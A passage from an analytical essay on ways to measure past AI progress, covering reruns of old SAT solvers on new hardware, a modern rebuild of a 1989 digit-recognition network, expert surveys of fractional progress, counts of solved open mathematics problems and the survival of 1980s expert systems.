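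However it ends, people will probably remember having expected it. Fischhoff and Beyth had their students' original probability estimates on paper, so they could show that the students misremembered them. None of the speakers quoted from the 1984 panel gave a probability, which is partly why Drew McDermott's "worst case" could later pass for a prediction. Senator doesn't give probabilities for the three endings either, so a reader in ten years will be able to find a sentence in the paper that seems to have predicted whatever happened.

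## Ways to measure past progress in AI

Researchers can rely less on memory when they check claims about past AI if someone has kept the old programs, the test data or a list of problems that were unsolved at the time.

### Old programs on new machines

A program that does better than its predecessor may have a better method, a faster computer or both. To separate the two, researchers can run the old program on a new machine and the new program on an old one. Suppose an equipment maker has 100 difficult orders and allows a program ten minutes to configure each. These invented figures are the numbers of orders completed:

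| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 20 | 30 |
| New program | 40 | 90 |

The new machine adds 10 orders with the old program but 50 with the new one, so its contribution depends on the program. One convention is to average the two figures, which gives (10 + 50) / 2 = 30 orders for the machine and (20 + 60) / 2 = 40 for the program. These add up to the total gain of 70.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) reports this experiment on SAT solvers, a kind of symbolic AI. A SAT solver tries to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For an equipment order, the formula might state that the customer needs a disk drive or a tape drive, that a disk drive needs a large adaptor, and that a large adaptor leaves no room for a tape drive. One solution is a disk drive, a large adaptor and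 no tape drive. This example has only eight possible combinations, but a formula with 300 variables has about 10^90. Since the late 1990s, the leading solvers have narrowed the search partly by identifying which choices caused a contradiction and adding a statement to the formula that rules out that combination.

Fichte and colleagues ran three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

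| Solver | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of the three old solvers* | 53 | 80 |
| *Average of the three new solvers* | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the new machine solved an average of 138 more problems than the old solvers on the old machine. By the same convention as before, better solvers account for 76 of these and faster hardware for 62. But the new machine alone added 27 problems and the new solvers alone added 41. The remaining 70, about half of the gain, required both.

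The result depends heavily on which programs represent each period. Twenty years of better hardware helped Grasp solve only three more problems, while siege solved 56 more. MapleSat19 won a solver competition in 2019 but did worst of the new solvers on the old machine, perhaps because its designers had tuned it for modern processors. If a problem counts as solved when any of a period's three solvers solves it, the old solvers on the new machine and the new solvers on the old machine tie at 124.

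The choice of problems and solvers also affects the comparison. People had already used this collection of problems to tune solvers, which favours the newer programs. But Fichte and colleagues avoided the largest modern problems, because the old computer could not have handled them, and left out old solvers that solved fewer than 20 problems even on the 2019 machine. Both decisions probably make the old programs look better.

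Even so, the experiment is useful evidence about symbolic AI after the expert-system boom. SAT solvers improved at least as much through new ideas as through better machines, whereas Sutton's argument that general methods win because computing gets cheaper could suggest that search programs improved only because machines did.

### An old design with modern training

If the original program no longer runs, someone can rebuild it from its published description and add later techniques one at a time. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did this in *Deep Neural Nets* with the digit reader that Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had described in 1989. The original network had about 1,000 units and learned from 7,291 images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. Karpathy thinks the digit reader was the first practical use of a network trained entirely by backpropagation.

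After reproducing the 1989 network, Karpathy added several techniques developed since then. These included data augmentation, which makes extra training examples by slightly altering existing ones, and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. According to Siji Weekly's *深度神经网络*, a Chinese summary of the work, these changes cut errors on the test images by 60 per cent. Training also ran about 3,000 times faster than in 1989.

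Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a teaching version of the exercise, requires students to improve the network without increasing the time it takes to read a digit. This condition separates the method from the hardware, because a machine that could run the 1989 network could also have run the better one, if anyone had known how to train it. Training the better network might still have been too slow on a 1989 computer, since techniques like dropout usually need more passes through the data.

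Karpathy's improved network shows how much the 1989 design could still gain from better training, but judging how good the original was for its time would require comparing it with other digit readers of the 1980s. Someone rebuilding an old system today also knows which techniques turned out to work, and can skip decades of failed experiments. A rebuilt system is also never exactly the same as the original. Karpathy, for example, had to replace the 1989 images with shrunken digits from a later collection.

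The digit reader is also an unusually favourable case, because its basic method is still in use. Karpathy found that the paper reads like a modern one, and the main change since then has been size. Siji Weekly puts the growth in datasets and models at about 100 million times. Someone who rebuilt MYCIN with a Bayesian network in place of its certainty factors would learn how much those factors had limited its performance. But if they also replaced the rules with a language model, little of MYCIN would be left to measure.

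### Asking experts how far they have come

Many parts of AI have no program to rerun, so in 2012 the economist Robin Hanson began asking specialists what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the previous twenty years. Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he told the specialists to use the subfield as people had defined it at the start of that period, because otherwise they might redefine it to fit whatever had gone well.

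Most answers were 10 per cent or less. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5 per cent for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan 10 per cent for knowledge representation, the study of how to encode knowledge for programs to use. Aaron Dollar thought robotic grasping had covered less than 1 per cent. Claire Cardie gave the highest figure for a subfield still short of human level, 20 per cent for programs that process language.

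If progress continues at the same speed, 5 per cent in twenty years means 400 years in total, or 380 more. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies this calculation to Hanson's answers and to a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The 2016 survey asked a similar question, but about the whole time each person had worked in their area.

| Who answered | Answers | Median years from 2020 to human level |
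|---|---|---|
| Hanson's specialists | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the area | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |

Newcomers may have arrived just as progress sped up, or they may have overrated recent work. Some of the gap could also come from how the forecasts are calculated. A researcher who answers "10 per cent" after four years in an area implies 36 more years at the same rate, while one who gives the same answer after twenty years implies 180. If people tend to choose a small round number regardless of experience, newcomers will seem more optimistic even when they are not.

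The assumption of constant speed matters even more. Suppose a subfield covers 5 per cent of the distance to human level in its first twenty years. At constant speed, it would need another 380 years to cover the rest. If its speed doubled every twenty years, it would cover 10 per cent in the next period, then 20, then 40, and reach human level after about 66 more years. In the 2016 survey, 67 per cent of respondents thought progress in their area was accelerating.

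A deeper problem is that nobody knows where the goal is. If a field has made five units of progress and its experts think the goal is 100 units from the start, they will answer 5 per cent. If 20 units later prove to be enough, the right answer was 25 per cent. Experts also disagree about what human level means. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz each told Hanson that constraint satisfaction, which includes problems like fitting parts into a cabinet, had reached human level at least twenty years earlier. Francesca Rossi, asked about constraint reasoning, said the field had come 10 per cent of the way and was slowing down.

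Later surveys mostly asked for dates, and those also shifted. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that people surveyed in 2016 and again in 2019 moved their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076. For the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey from 2022. But when asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, they gave even odds by 2116.

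By 2026 some of these forecasts were clearly too slow. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected that it would be 27 years before AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026, about three years after the survey.

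Mathematics may be an extreme case, because programs can check proofs and so help models learn. But the mistake extends beyond research mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that both specialists and people with strong forecasting records underestimated progress on three standard tests, two of which covered general knowledge and reading.

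Hanson's older answers were no better as forecasts. Cardie's estimate implied that programs would need about 80 more years from 2013 to process language as well as people do, and Kautz's 2016 estimate for language implied 180 years. Ten years later, language models were translating, answering questions and writing software for more than a billion users. The field may have already covered more of the distance than its experts thought, or it may have sped up afterward. The percentages cannot show which, so they are weak evidence of how much the earlier work achieved. They also rely on people's memory of where a field stood twenty years before, which hindsight can bias.

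### Counting problems from a fixed list

One way to measure progress is to list unsolved problems and later count how many have been solved, since a count is harder to misremember than an impression. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than the total for 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

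No plausible correction would erase an increase of that size, but the share of problems solved varies a great deal with the list used. In October 2026 OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and described 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved. The paper also compares the results with ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), for which language models compare problems in pairs and judge which is more important. The research organisation Epoch AI instead had mathematicians grade the significance of a much smaller set, as described in *About FrontierMath*. In August an article at Understanding AI said that AI had solved three problems from that set, mostly less interesting ones.

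| List | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most discussed in papers | 100 | 32 in six months | 32% |
| Most important, as judged by language models | 500 | 90 in OpenAI's October release | 18% |
| Given by OpenAI to its model | about 4,000 | about 234 in full | 6% |
| Graded by mathematicians for Epoch AI | 50 | 3 by August 2026 | 6% |

Some of the differences are due to timing, since the Epoch AI count came before the biggest results. The first row also covers everything resolved in six months, while the second and third cover a single release by one company. But the choice of denominator matters too. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, and even if all 372 of OpenAI's were among them, they would be less than 1 per cent of the total.

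A longer list of problems is not necessarily fairer. Terence Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, points out that anyone can generate unlimited open problems, such as working out a very distant digit of pi, but that few of them would teach anybody anything. He compares this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Good problems are running out because AI is solving them faster than people can think of good new ones. If so, the number of problems solved will eventually grow more slowly even if the programs keep improving.

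Lists of problems also change over time. ProofAtlas ranks only problems that it considers open or whose resolution is uncertain, and its later editions drop the ones that have been settled, so anyone measuring progress has to keep an old edition. The date a problem is marked as solved can also be misleading. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős went from "open" to "solved" on a well-known website between January 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years before and nobody had noticed.

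Ranking problems by fame can make past progress in AI look slower than it was. If the ranking counts mentions over many decades, a problem solved in 1995 had less time to accumulate them than one that stayed open until 2026, so earlier successes are less likely to make the top 100. A list drawn up in 1990 and never revised would avoid this bias. It would miss problems that became important later, but those could go on a second list with its own date.

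Counts of first achievements can also mislead when the achievements are loosely defined. In the 1980s, a program called Racter was credited with writing a book. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* explains that Racter was simple special-purpose software, and that people were interested in the book only because a computer had written it. Any list that included "AI writes a book" without specifying how good the book had to be would have counted it as achieved some forty years ago. Mathematics largely avoids this, since a proof either settles the stated problem or doesn't.

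### How expert systems score

Two of these methods give at least a partial score for expert systems. On Hanson's question, the most relevant answers are from Faltings and Kautz, who put constraint satisfaction at human level by the mid-1990s. AT&T's PROSE did similar work. Shanahan's figure of 10 per cent for knowledge representation is almost no evidence about the 1980s, because he was looking back from 2012 to about 1992, when the expert-system boom was already over. XCON also seems to have reached human level at configuring computers, if DEC's experts were right that it would do the job better than people. For medicine as a whole, the percentage would have been far lower. Expert systems therefore score much higher on narrow tasks than on broad fields.

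The second score comes from a fixed list. Gill followed up the systems in a 1987 catalogue and found that about a third were still thriving in 1992. This score is better than the first because survival is easier to judge than distance from human ability. To compare the methods, someone would need to do a similar count of the neural network projects that companies started around 1990. Senator's figure for failed generative AI pilots can't be used for this, because a pilot is an experiment and the catalogue listed commercial systems.

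The same catalogue would be more informative if it recorded what became of each task as well as each program. If a company dropped its expert system but a rule engine now does the job, the program failed but the symbolic approach survived. If a neural network now does the job, the symbolic approach was replaced too. If nobody does the job any more, as with Xerox's disk unit, the case isn't evidence for either approach.

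Rerunning expert systems on new hardware would reveal less than it did for SAT solvers. MYCIN would give the same advice faster, and XCON hardly searched, so more computing power would help it little. Running versions of the same program from different years on the same cases would be more informative. With XCON's rules from 1980, 1984 and 1989 and a few hundred orders from each year, a researcher could measure how much the extra rules improved accuracy and how quickly an old version went out of date. Adding a modern configurator and a language model to the test would show how much later methods had improved on the rules.

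Such a test needs the rules, the component descriptions, the orders, and configurations that experts had approved. Old code is hard to find even for SAT solvers, which researchers had entered in public competitions. Fichte and colleagues compared the search for twenty-year-old code to "digging through a burnt library". The source code of one solver, siege, seems to be lost, and another would not run on any modern system they tried. Companies had less reason than researchers to keep old versions or let outsiders copy them. Upkeep would be even harder to reconstruct, because a saved copy of the rules doesn't record how many hours people spent changing them.
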